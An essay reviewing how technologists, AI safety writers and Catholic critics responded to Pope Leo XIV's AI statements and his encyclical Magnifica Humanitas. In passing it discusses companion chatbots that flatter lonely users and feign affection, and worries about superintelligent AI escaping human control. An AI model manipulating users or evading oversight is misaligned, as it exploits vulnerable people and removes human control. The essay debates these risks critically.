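# How the tech industry and the AI ethics community received Pope Leo XIV's teaching on AI

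## What Leo XIV said about AI in 2025, and why an encyclical was expected

Pope Leo XIV, born Robert Francis Prevost, became head of the Catholic Church on 8 May 2025. He is the first pope from the United States and earned a mathematics degree before his Church career. Two days after his election, he named artificial intelligence as one of the challenges the Church had to meet, and he discussed it throughout the year in messages to conferences, an interview and social media posts. People who build and fund AI and people who study its harms responded, some with praise and some with ridicule. On 25 May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), a long teaching letter on AI, which drew a second round of reactions.

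### Encyclicals and *Rerum novarum*

The letter is an encyclical, a formal document in which a pope sets out the Church's position on doctrine, morality or social questions. Popes traditionally wrote encyclicals to their bishops, but modern popes often address them to everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed them among the highest forms of papal document. They do not carry the weight of infallible dogma, as the Indianapolis television station WRTV explained in *Pope Leo XIV set to release first encyclical focused on artificial intelligence*. They also have no legal force over companies or parliaments, so their influence outside the Church depends on persuasion.

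Leo XIV's model is *Rerum novarum* ("Of New Things"), which Pope Leo XIII published in 1891, when industrialisation had made a few factory owners very rich. Leo XIII wrote that these men had laid on the labouring poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". He backed trade unions, living wages and safer workplaces, but he also defended private property and rejected socialism and class struggle. Later popes built on the letter, and the resulting teaching on work, property, the state and economic justice is called Catholic social teaching. Two of its terms appear in nearly everything Leo XIV says about AI. Human dignity is the worth every person has simply by existing, whatever they can do or produce. The common good is the social conditions that let all people flourish.

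*Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*, published in Transformer, credited the 1891 letter with helping to inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic movement. The credit for child labour laws is probably generous, since Britain had begun restricting child labour in factories decades earlier. Still, politicians had once taken up a pope's ideas about an industrial upheaval, and people who wanted rules for AI hoped it could happen again.

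### From the choice of name to the December audience

Leo XIV explained his choice of name to the cardinals on 10 May 2025 (*Meeting with the College of Cardinals*). He said he had several reasons, but the main one was that Leo XIII had addressed "the social question in the context of the first great industrial revolution". The Church, he said, now offered its social teaching in response to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI, which posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". AI took up part of one sentence in an address mostly about the Church's own life and the legacy of Pope Francis, who had died in April. By Leo XIV's account, he took the name from Leo XIII's response to industrialisation, and AI was the present-day case. Newspapers soon simplified this slightly, reporting that he had named himself because of AI.

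In June, Leo XIV devoted a message to AI, written for a two-day conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance. *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference* (Leo XIV, 2025), dated 17 June and released on 20 June, called AI an exceptional product of human genius but, in a phrase borrowed from Francis, "above all else a tool". Leo said that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. He therefore proposed to judge AI by whether it serves the whole person's material, intellectual and spiritual development.

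In the same message, he drew his best-known distinction of that summer, writing that access to data, however extensive, "must not be confused with intelligence". He said intelligence involves openness to the ultimate questions of life and an orientation toward the true and the good. He was defining the word, not predicting which tasks machines will master. He applied the distinction to children, saying that no generation had ever had such quick access to information and worrying about what AI might do to their "intellectual and neurological development".

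Shorter statements followed. Later in June, Leo told legislators from 68 countries that AI should serve human beings and not diminish or replace them, according to Mares (2026) in *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence is coming*. In July, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, signed a message on the pope's behalf to the AI for Good summit, a United Nations event. The message, as summarised in Vatican City State's *Message from His Holiness Leo XIV to the AI for Good*, said that AI works quickly and efficiently but cannot take a person's place in moral judgment or in forming real relationships.

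Leo made his harshest remark of 2025 about AI in a 30 July interview with Elise Allen, a correspondent for the Catholic news site Crux. The interview was for a biography that appeared in Spanish on 18 September. Christopher Lamb, in *Pope Leo says he is concerned by 'some things' happening*, quoted him warning against "the extremely rich people who are investing in artificial intelligence" while "totally ignoring the value of human beings and of humanity". He was criticising wealthy investors, not AI companies in general or the engineers who work for them.

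His reasons were mostly about work. In the US bishops' conference's fuller account, *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI*, he tied human dignity to the ability to use one's gifts, produce something and earn a living. He said that if automation left only a few people with the means to live well, there would be "a huge problem coming down the line", and that this was one of the issues in the back of his mind when he chose his name. He also said he had refused someone permission to build an AI pope that would grant personal audiences on a website, but added that the Church was "not against the advances of technology, not at all".

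The Builders AI Forum met at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome on 6 and 7 November to support AI products that serve the Church's mission. In the Holy See Press Office's *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the "Builders AI Forum"* (2025), Leo wrote that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's act of creation, and that it carries moral weight because "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". He asked everyone who builds AI, not only the forum's participants, to make "moral discernment", or careful judgment about what is right in a particular case, a basic part of their work. The same call was also posted on X, where the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked it with a meme.

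A few days later, executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI attended a conference on children and AI in the Apostolic Palace. According to Transformer, Leo urged governments there to update data protection laws and called for ethical standards in the development and use of AI. Mares reported that when a high school student in the United States asked about homework that month, Leo advised using AI so that "if it disappeared tomorrow, you would still know how to think".

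Leo XIV (2025) opened his last major text of the year, *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference*, by asking on 5 December how AI could serve the common good and not merely "accumulate wealth and power in the hands of a few". He criticized what he called the "paralyzing idea" that the technology follows an inevitable path. He argued that people could still steer it if politics, business, finance, schools, citizens and religious communities accepted joint responsibility. The text repeated his June passages on children almost word for word, but his emphasis had shifted from the intentions of the people using AI to who decides how it develops.

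### Why technology companies were already listening

Most of the companies had heard from the Vatican before. The Wall Street Journal traced about a decade of contacts in a June 2025 article that Fox Business carried as *Pope Leo*. Its reporters spoke to nearly 30 technology executives, clergymen, and the historians and futurists they had consulted. Many of the conversations with the Vatican had been secret, so the account relies heavily on the memories of participants, who have some interest in how the story is told.

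In 2016 the Vatican hosted Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google, among others. Bishop Paul Tighe, an Irish Vatican official, helped organise the Minerva Dialogues, a series of closed-door meetings between churchmen and technology leaders. They first discussed the promise of digital technology, later political polarisation and then, increasingly, AI. Tighe recalled people from the industry telling him that AI would raise questions about the future of humanity and that they wanted to talk to "all the traditional sources of wisdom".

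Microsoft went further in early 2019, when it approached Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then head of the Pontifical Academy for Life, to propose a meeting with its president, Brad Smith. Paglia's staff suspected that Smith wanted the Vatican's endorsement and that "maybe it's about sales". Paglia met him anyway, liked him immediately and brought him to Francis. The two men laid the groundwork for the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 12-page pledge published in 2020. Its signatories promised not to violate users' privacy or human rights and not to deepen discrimination. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco signed, but Google and OpenAI had not by June 2025.

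Audiences with Francis became customary for the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere both had one, and Markus Pflitsch of the quantum computing firm Terra Quantum called his the "Holy Grail". The Journal reported that executives hoped to share the benefits of their technology, but also to win over a moral authority and perhaps steer its influence on governments. Francis and the companies agreed only in part, since many companies preferred voluntary guidelines like the Rome Call and he asked in 2023 for a binding international treaty.

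Leo also drew heavily on *Antiqua et nova* ("The Ancient and the New"), a 117-paragraph note on AI that the Vatican's doctrinal and culture departments issued in January 2025, under Francis. According to *Pope Leo is focused on AI*, from Religion News Service, the note called for stronger protection for workers and young people and a condemnation of AI's use in warfare, surveillance and the manipulation of truth. It also warns that a handful of companies could gain wealth and power at everyone else's expense. Leo quoted its definition of intelligence in his June message and cited it again when he told the November forum that invention comes from a creative capacity God has given.

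Before they elected Leo, some European cardinals gathering in Rome complained that AI was crowding God out of modern life, and some African cardinals worried about the industry's demand for minerals from their countries. When Google, Meta, Anthropic, Cohere and Palantir sent executives to the June conference, they were continuing an old relationship with the Vatican under a new pope whose intentions they did not yet know.

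### Who expected an encyclical, and on what evidence

By early August 2025, many Vatican observers expected a major document on AI. Religion News Service attributed this to how often Leo raised the subject and to his choice of name, and asked people close to the Vatican's work on AI what he ought to write. Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, feared a world in which most people have no job, or no meaningful one. "We need a new 'Rerum Novarum' for the digital age," he said, one that would defend the workers AI harms most. He also wanted the Church to speed up its moral thinking without using its authority to slow AI down.

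Matthew Sanders was firmer on that last point, arguing that a papal appeal to halt AI development would be a waste of time because the United States and China are racing each other and neither will stop. His argument is serious, but he also runs Longbeard, a company that builds AI products for the Church, so he has a stake in the answer. John-Clark Levin, an AI researcher at the Yorktown Institute, a think tank in Washington, feared instead that Leo would write about the AI of 2025 and neglect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across nearly all mental tasks, and the superhuman systems that might follow.

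Firmer evidence than the pope's choice of name came in November, when Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, head of the Vatican's doctrinal department, signalled that the first encyclical would deal with AI and "the general situation of society". Esparza (2026) reported this in *Magnifica Humanitas*, adding that Vatican officials had been confirming since the summer that Leo was working on a foundational document.

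The date was less certain. In December, Transformer cited sources in touch with the Vatican who expected the text within weeks, perhaps on a fitting feast day such as that of the Holy Innocents (28 December) or Thomas Aquinas (28 January). Transformer expected Leo to focus on child safety, lost jobs and damaged human relationships and to leave existential risk aside, although a group of activists was petitioning him to take AGI more seriously. An unnamed State Department official said the department was "actively talking to the Vatican in advance of the encyclical". Some supporters of AI regulation feared a repeat of *Laudato si'*, Francis's encyclical on the environment, which had shifted opinion polls slightly but, in their view, changed little else.

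In early January, Esparza did better on the date by looking at precedent. Popes had timed social encyclicals in 1931, 1961 and 1981 to anniversaries of *Rerum novarum*, so 15 May 2026 seemed possible. He also repeated the title that the Italian press was reporting, *Magnifica Humanitas*. By 14 May, Axios, in *Pope Leo sets Catholics on collision course with AI* (2026), was telling readers to expect a signature as soon as the next day.

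### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), and published it ten days later. It runs to about 42,300 words, three times the length of *Rerum novarum*. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, in *The Encyclical Letter*, lists an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion. The first two chapters cover the Church's social doctrine and its principles, and AI first appears in the title of the third, on technology and dominance. Most popes have left the launch of an encyclical to their cardinals, but Leo presented this one himself. Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah was there with him, according to *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026).

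The Italian press got the title right. The release date Esparza predicted was actually the day the encyclical was signed, and even the latest feast day suggested by Transformer's sources was about four months off. The forecasters did better on substance. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Leo called for guardrails so that AI would ease inequality and poverty, better conditions for workers, and limits on technology companies' power over computing resources. This is close to what Green had asked for in August. But the people who had talked about jobs, children and loneliness had said much less about war. Leo condemned the military use of AI at length and called the Church's just war theory, its traditional test of when fighting is justified, outdated. He also apologised for the Church's part in slavery. Fernández's vague phrase about the general situation of society was the advance description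 that best fitted the finished text.

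## Moral discernment as a duty of AI builders

Participants in the Builders AI Forum heard Leo's message on the morning of 7 November 2025 (Catholic News Agency, 2025). The same day, Leo posted three lightly adapted sentences from it on X, where a far larger audience saw them without the rest of the text.

The opening line about God's creation is religious, but the next step in the argument doesn't require belief in God. If every design choice expresses a view of humanity, someone who decides how a system treats its users has already taken a view of what those users are and what is good for them. Design therefore carries moral weight, and the people who do it need moral discernment.

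Leo's "every" is too strong, since an engineer choosing between two ways of compressing a file is hardly taking a position on human nature. But a weaker premise is enough, because many choices plainly do involve such a position, such as how to define success for a recommendation system or how many innocent people a fraud detector may flag. That premise alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because an engineer could agree that design has moral weight and still think that legislators or customers should do the judging. The best reply on Leo's behalf is that builders make these choices first, often years before any legislator hears of the product, and customers usually can't see them.

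Leo asked AI builders to do more than obey the law. Legislators set general prohibitions in advance, based on the products they know about. Discernment requires builders to consider what their own particular product will do to people, even if that product is legal. In the full message, which the Holy See Press Office published, Leo looked beyond the capabilities of AI and asked "who we are becoming" by building it. He wanted systems to reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life, but he gave no method for weighing these against each other or against revenue.

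### The case of the affectionate chatbot

Leo has spoken several times about chatbots that behave like friends. In January 2026 he warned that replacing relationships with AI systems could damage the social, cultural and political fabric of society, according to Times journalist Clarence-Smith in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid*. He later told students in Cameroon that AI risked "hollowing out" real relationships.

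Suppose a company is deciding whether its companion chatbot should tell a lonely user that it missed him. In most places the law would allow this, perhaps with a notice that the user is talking to software. A builder who follows Leo has to consider more than the law. The message is false, since by Leo's account software can't miss anyone. It will probably bring the user back more often, which is good for the company but may be bad for him. And the company would be treating his loneliness as something to prolong, when a friend would want it to end.

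Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, discussed the Cameroon speech in a newsletter essay, *Divine Intervention in AI*. He agreed with Leo that AI which flatters people and cuts them off from others makes humanity smaller, but insisted that this is "a design choice, not a foregone conclusion". He wrote that Inflection built its chatbot Pi to encourage users to seek more social contact in person. He was describing his own product and gave no figures on whether Pi's users saw more of their friends, but the example shows that a company could build the same kind of product either way. Hoffman also admitted that powerful technologies tend to follow the strongest incentives, and a company whose chatbot encourages users to see other people gives up some of the time they would spend with its product.

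The encyclical is less strict on this point than some Catholics wanted. Leo wrote that the artificial imitation of empathy, friendship "and even love" can be "engaging and at times genuinely helpful". Ned Desmond, a Catholic who lives in Silicon Valley, called the statement "incredibly damaging" in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*. He pointed to people whose attachment to chatbots had ended in psychosis, self-harm or suicide, and said the pope was in effect telling the faithful that such products were harmless.

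That overstates what Leo wrote. "At times genuinely helpful" is compatible with "often dangerous", and in the preceding paragraph he had said that these systems simulate empathy without understanding anything they produce. Desmond's practical complaint is stronger. He wanted a definite rule and found one in an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, Hoffman's co-founder at Inflection and now head of Microsoft AI, who wrote that developers must "engineer the illusion of consciousness out of the products". Engineers can apply that rule directly. Leo's sentence leaves the matter to case-by-case judgment, and a company that wants to sell an affectionate AI companion could quote it in its favour.

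### Andreessen's meme

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and Mistral AI, and he sits on Meta's board. Over the weekend after Leo's post, he reposted it with a still of Katherine Stoeffel looking sceptical as she interviewed the actress Sydney Sweeney for GQ magazine. Stoeffel had asked Sweeney more than once about the criticism of her American Eagle jeans advertisement, and Sweeney had declined to give her view.

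Andreessen added no argument, so readers had to work out what he meant. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) took the sceptical face to show Andreessen's own displeasure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the picture likened the pope to Stoeffel, as an earnest scold pressing a moral question on someone who didn't need to answer it. Mowshowitz's reading fits better with how people were using the image at the time, since many on the right had enjoyed the interview as a defeat for progressive moralising.

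Many people in and around the industry liked the pope's post. The musician Grimes called it "one of the most important things ever said". Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who now speaks about AI risk, wrote "Well said" and added that it was telling which technologists had mocked it. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon made a friendly joke, telling the pope he would enjoy Roon's account.

The criticism of Andreessen was less friendly. According to Gizmodo, it seems to have started when a user replied, "Don't mock the pope." Others brought up his firm's investments, and a startup founder, Daniel Francis, accused him of mainly funding "gambling apps, cheating apps, and bot farms". Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, said Andreessen was so set against reducing AI's risks that he now mocked a pope for mentioning ethics. Roon complained of an age of "vice signaling", in which people who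 once sat through an annoying moral lecture conclude that virtue itself is obsolete. Another user worried that the public would come to hate the industry and a future administration would regulate it "to a halt".

Andreessen deleted the meme, then several days of other posts, and unfollowed a number of accounts, including Grimes's. The blogger Scott Alexander put "Pope making Marc Andreessen shut up for one day" last on his list of Catholic miracles that made him question his atheism.

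On Monday 10 November the Tech Oversight Project, a Washington group that campaigns against large technology companies, put out a press release, *ICYMI* (2025). In it, the group's director, Sacha Haworth, attacked "Silicon Valley's self-styled God-Kings". The release also presented a new post by Leo, on human dignity and the common good, as his dignified answer to Andreessen. The post did not mention Andreessen, and Leo had been making the same points since June.

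It is hard to say how one-sided the reaction was, and nobody seems to have counted. One user marvelled that "all of tech Twitter" had turned on Andreessen, while Gizmodo thought that his defenders might have outnumbered his critics. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, praised Andreessen as "brilliant and principled" without defending the meme. Dan Elton defended the meme and asked what anyone could still laugh at if not the pope. He was dismayed to see Andreessen give in to a culture of political correctness that he considered hostile to free speech. Mowshowitz replied that people objected to contempt for the very idea of responsibility, not to jokes about the pope, and that free speech had nothing to do with it. He allowed that a deleted AI video of the pope, which he had not seen, might have been funny. He was right about free speech, since Andreessen took down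 his own posts after other people criticised him.

Mike Solana, who edits the technology publication Pirate Wires, guessed that almost none of the people who had furiously defended the pope on Saturday night went to mass on Sunday morning, and he attributed their defense to "status games". Mowshowitz answered that he and others backed Leo because what Leo said was true, and that their religion had no bearing on it. That is a fair defense of the argument, which an atheist can accept without the opening line about creation. But Solana may have been partly right about motives. Eth himself thought that people in technology had disliked Andreessen for years and kept quiet out of fear until enough others spoke up. Some of the outrage, then, was about Andreessen, and something else would have set it off if this dispute had not.

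### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Andreessen comes closest to an argument in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed "tech ethics" among the campaign's names. His strongest line is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". On this view, AI will find drugs, catch diseases earlier and prevent car crashes, so anyone who delays it by a year is partly to blame for the deaths it would have prevented that year.

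Leo had asked builders to think about what they were building, which a company can do while still moving quickly. He had not asked anyone to slow down, so the argument against slowing down mostly fails as a reply to him. The argument also applies only to some AI, such as a diagnostic tool whose delay may lead to deaths. It probably does not apply to an app that flatters lonely teenagers, and somebody has to tell the two apart. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a similar argument in 2025 when he wrote that a shortage of computing power would force a choice between curing cancer and improving public education. Clarence-Smith pointed out that companies might put commercial uses ahead of both.

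Andreessen's argument has some force if discernment in practice means review boards and postponed launches. Delay can also harm people, and a builder who counts only the harm a product might do, and not the harm of withholding it, is judging badly. But weighing those harms is itself a moral judgment about a particular case, which is what Leo had asked for.

### Peter Thiel's objections

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has argued against Leo in more detail, though the reports of what he said vary in quality. In the best-supported remark, made at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June 2026, he said that by calling for AI regulation Leo was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". CNN reported the remark, and National Catholic Reporter and Common Dreams relayed CNN's account. When National Catholic Reporter mentioned it again in September,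 it left out "inadvertently", which made Thiel seem to accuse Leo of treachery when his claim was about the consequences of Leo's position. Thiel reasoned that the encyclical might influence policymakers in the United States but was unlikely to influence China's, so only the United States would slow down in the AI race.

Thiel had brought the pope into his religious speculations earlier. Clarence-Smith, citing The Spectator, reports that Thiel discussed candidates for the Antichrist, the great deceiver whom Christian tradition expects before the end of the world, at an invitation-only lecture in Cambridge in January 2026. He warned of the danger of a pope aligned with a "woke" American president such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which falls short of calling Leo the Antichrist. *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that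 openly supports the pope, makes a stronger claim. It cites leaked recordings of lectures in San Francisco in which Thiel supposedly named Leo as a possible Antichrist and advised Vice President JD Vance to ignore the pope on moral matters. That version deserves caution unless a less partisan source confirms it.

In a July 2026 essay, Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe imagined the Antichrist as a benevolent technocrat who talks about safety, ethics and global coordination and uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Fortune (2026) observed that this description also precisely fits the people who want to regulate Thiel.

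Leo's November 2025 post asked builders to examine their own work and mentioned no regulator, so the fear of concentrated authority, though reasonable, doesn't apply to it. The point about China does apply, because a company that gives up a profitable design for reasons of conscience may lose customers to a less scrupulous rival, whether in China or at home. This is a good reason to doubt that discernment will be enough by itself. It is also a standard argument for common rules, which Thiel did not mean to support.

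### Silence in 2026, and some endorsements

When the encyclical appeared in May 2026, most heads of the large AI companies said nothing about it publicly. *The Grand Humbling*, from the newsletter Letters from Leo, cited NBC News and The New York Times and named Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk among those who stayed silent. Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, shared the full text and replied "yes" to an excerpt. *The Grand Humbling* suggested that the chief executives may have decided they could outlast the pope.

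Father Philip Larrey, a philosophy professor at Boston College who has introduced technology executives to Church leaders for years, had a more mundane explanation. When Angelus, a Catholic magazine, asked what he had heard from his contacts in Silicon Valley, he answered "Nothing." He thought many of them would ignore the document, which was very long, full of quotations from earlier popes and written in "Vaticanese". "Unfortunately, I don't think it's on their radar," he said. Larrey was speaking soon after publication, but his account is more believable than a theory about strategy because he knows these people and did not want to reach that conclusion. The general public was more interested. *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel* (Fauria, 2026) described an Instagram video, with more than three million views, of two friends studying the encyclical over margaritas.

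Some of the people who had sided with Leo in November, when the question was whether builders should have a conscience, were less enthusiastic about the encyclical, which also asked for laws. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *RTMH*, thought it could do good as one voice in a balanced debate, but he pointed to Europe as a warning of what happens without that balance. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had been heartened in November when hosts of a technology business show said that pointing out a technology's harms did not make someone an enemy of progress. In May, according to Letters from Leo, he complained that the Church had taken on the "awkward role of the European technocratic regulatory advocate".

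In an essay of 26 August, Bill Gates wrote that he was "fascinated" by the encyclical and that it "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done", National Catholic Reporter reported. Like Dorsey, Gates does not run a leading AI laboratory. Ro Khanna, the congressman for part of Silicon Valley, met Leo in August and then wrote to the heads of eight companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, to ask how they intended to align their technology with the encyclical.

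The autumn reading groups may be better evidence about the people Leo was addressing in 2025. In November, Dulle (2026) reported in *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo's A.I. encyclical* on three recent events where AI industry insiders, from various religions and none, met for reflective readings of the text. Three events are very few for an industry this size. Still, Larrey had feared that people in Silicon Valley would miss the document's message, and some of them were making time to read it.

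### Catholic objections to working with the builders

Other Catholics thought Leo had asked too little. Matthew Walther, who edits a Catholic literary magazine, published an op-ed in The New York Times the day after the launch. New Savanna's *Eh?* (2026) quotes him as writing that for people like him, who see the rise of AI as "unambiguously evil", Leo's emphasis on using it ethically was "a nonstarter". Leo had opened the encyclical with the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who try to build a tower to heaven. Walther thought Leo had drawn the wrong moral from it. In a passage quoted in The Week's *AI*, he wrote that the lesson was "Don't build it!" rather than to consult more stakeholders.

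This challenges the premise of the November post. If nobody should build AI, asking its builders for discernment only helps them do wrong more thoughtfully. Walther is right that discernment means little unless builders can decide not to build, and a greeting to people who had come to Rome to develop AI products was unlikely to dwell on that possibility. He is less convincing about AI as a whole. His examples are of machines doing people's reading, writing, teaching and doctoring for them, and they don't show that a program for finding tumours on scans is also evil.

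In a longer essay, The Lamp's *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, Walther complained that the encyclical would not give a single programmer second thoughts about the transformation of his industry. He also passed on his wife's suggestion that Leo could have banned or restricted AI in Catholic schools. This is the essay's most practical idea, because a pope has authority over Catholic schools but not over OpenAI. Walther expected little from popes and put his hope in ordinary Catholics who read books, take long walks and talk to each other. Douthat's *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?* also counted disappointed sceptics among the most notable groups to respond. It cited Greg Conti of Princeton, who wondered why the pope had to declare an age of AI already when he could have called for resistance.

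Walther and Desmond both disliked seeing Christopher Olah of Anthropic on the Vatican's stage. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that even before the launch, critics had accused the Vatican of tacitly endorsing a technology giant. Walther asked readers to imagine Leo XIII inviting John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of his day, to hear him speak on the dignity of labour. Desmond saw Olah's invitation as a reward for Anthropic's courtship of religious leaders. He also thought the Church's patient method of meeting and listening was hopeless against an industry moving "at light speed", and pictured "high fives all around" in Silicon Valley.

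*Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* (McLellan, 2026) reports a senior Vatican official's explanation that the Church did not usually invite outsiders to such events and had done so to show how much it wanted to take part in the discussions already under way. Leo told the audience that the Church did not possess "technical answers" but brought "a wisdom concerning the human". He called it a great sign of hope that people with such differences could listen to one another. Father Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, said industry leaders were worried, perhaps even frightened, by what they were making and had asked the Church for partnership. He said it would be "morally reprehensible" to refuse them.

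The Rockefeller comparison is only partly fair. Olah sat beside a pope who was demanding that governments regulate companies like Anthropic, and he used his own speech to ask for outside critics. But Anthropic also gained prestige that its competitors did not, and the Vatican already had ties to the company, which credits Bishop Paul Tighe as a contributor to the document that guides its chatbot, Claude. Larrey, who approved of the invitation, wished that Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg had been on the stage too. Their presence would have made it much harder to accuse the pope of endorsing one company.

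## Whether AI can think, and which of its dangers matter most

While technology companies cultivated their contacts at the Vatican, John-Clark Levin was trying to warn the pope about AGI, which some of those companies hoped to build. By December 2025 he had gathered about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests to persuade the Vatican to take AGI seriously. He half-jokingly called them the "AI Avengers". Hart followed the campaign in *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, a report for The Verge. To "AGI-pill" someone is Silicon Valley slang for convincing them that AGI is possible and may come soon.

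Levin, a research lead at Kurzweil Technologies, wanted the Vatican to treat AGI as plausible and to hold a formal scientific consultation on it, probably under one of the pontifical academies, as Francis had done on climate change. He also hoped to get the subject into the encyclical. He did not ask the pope to predict AGI or revise any theology. He objected to treating AGI as one more item within AI policy, comparing this to judging the Industrial Revolution by the spinning jenny alone.

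The case for lobbying a pope was largely diplomatic. Leo leads 1.4 billion Catholics, and the Holy See is neutral enough that it might bring the United States and China into the same discussion. He is also an American with a mathematics degree, so he might find the mostly American AI companies easier to talk to than his predecessors did. Levin said those companies were flooding into the Vatican, and he wanted to reach Leo first. Hart could not verify Levin's claim but found it credible.

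Levin's efforts produced few visible results. In November he arranged a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside the Builders AI Forum, and more people wanted to attend the dinner than the venue could hold. One participant gave him a spare place at a group audience with Leo, but he lost his chance to speak to the pope when two groups were merged into a larger room. He handed a one-page letter to a secretary and expected a form reply at best. He reported that everyone he had spoken to at the Vatican was receptive, but polite interest is weak evidence of influence, and the encyclical did not discuss AGI. Levin still praised it in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical* as "a powerful invitation to worldwide engagement".

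### Paragraphs 98 and 99

Leo described what AI is in two consecutive paragraphs, and much of the later argument is about how they fit together. In paragraph 98 he warned that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. He added that even the designers have only a "limited understanding" of their systems, which they have "cultivated" more than built. Developers set the conditions for training, and the model's inner workings develop during it. As a result, scientists do not yet understand basic aspects of how these systems represent information and compute with it.

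One reader of thezvi's review on the forum LessWrong thought Leo had taken the image of AI models being grown from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would wipe out humanity. The reader regretted that nothing else from the book had made an impression. But AI researchers were already using the image before the book came out, so it does not show that Leo or his drafters had read it.

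In paragraph 99, Leo wrote that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", though they often surpass people in speed and computing capacity. He said they have no body or moral conscience and feel neither joy nor pain. In his view, they can simulate empathy but "do not understand what they produce", because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He described what engineers call learning as a statistical adaptation that can be very effective without any inner growth.

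Readers on both sides have tended to conflate three claims: that AI has no soul or inner experience, that it does not understand what it writes, and that it can never become more capable than people. Leo makes the first two and derives the second from the first, which works only if understanding requires experience. If understanding a poem about grief includes knowing what grief feels like, then a machine that feels nothing cannot understand the poem. But we also say that a lawyer understands a contract if she can explain it, apply it to a new case and notice when a clause is missing. Finding out whether a machine can do those things requires testing it, rather than appealing to a doctrine of the soul.

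The claim about capability does not follow from the claims about feeling and understanding. A chess program feels nothing and, by Leo's standard, understands nothing, yet it beats every grandmaster. Leo does not say in these paragraphs that AI will always remain below people, and he concedes that it already outdoes them in some respects. Nor does capability imply experience, since a machine that outperformed people at every job might still have none. So a reader can accept all of paragraph 99 and still fear a system that nobody can control, because such a system could pursue harmful aims effectively without feeling anything about them.

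Leo still sounds too sure about what AI is not. In *Idols of the Valley*, published in The New Atlantis, the conservative political analyst Yuval Levin asked how anyone can be confident about what these systems are not when even their designers barely know how they work. He found Leo's answers intuitively right but thought Leo had assumed them without argument. Leo could reply that he knows machines have no conscience because of what a conscience is, and that he does not need to inspect any machine. That is a reasonable defence of the moral and spiritual items on his list, but a weaker defence of the claim that AI does not understand, which is at least partly about how the machines work.

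### The missing superintelligence

The AI safety community consists of researchers and commentators concerned mainly with loss of control over very capable AI, including the risk of human extinction. Some of its best-known writers welcomed the encyclical but were disappointed by it, for much the same reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was very happy that Leo took AI seriously and called paragraph 98 one of the document's best statements. But he argued that Leo dealt only with relatively mundane dangers, and never asked what happens when AI is much smarter than people, because Leo denied that AI could be a mind.

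In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on existential risk, hoped the Church would join a broad alliance against reckless AI companies. He could forgive what he saw as a superficial treatment of work and automation, but he found it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document left out human extinction. He traced the omission to paragraph 99, which denies that AI has real intelligence, and suggested that someone who believes this may easily go on to assume that AI can never challenge humanity's position.

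That may explain the omission, but the Vatican's earlier texts count against this explanation. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong*, pointed out that *Antiqua et nova* had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk in January 2025. That note, which also supplied the account of intelligence that Leo used, took AGI seriously while denying that machines are intelligent in the human sense. In the passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, it described AGI as a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass human intelligence, then warned of the danger of putting an artifact in God's place.

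Other people around the Vatican had gone further. Father Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met, Transformer reported in December. The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican's doctrinal office, wrote that AGI could have consequences that "risk escaping human control", according to Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*. The commission tied that risk to people weakening or abandoning parts of their own intelligence, not to a machine turning on its makers.

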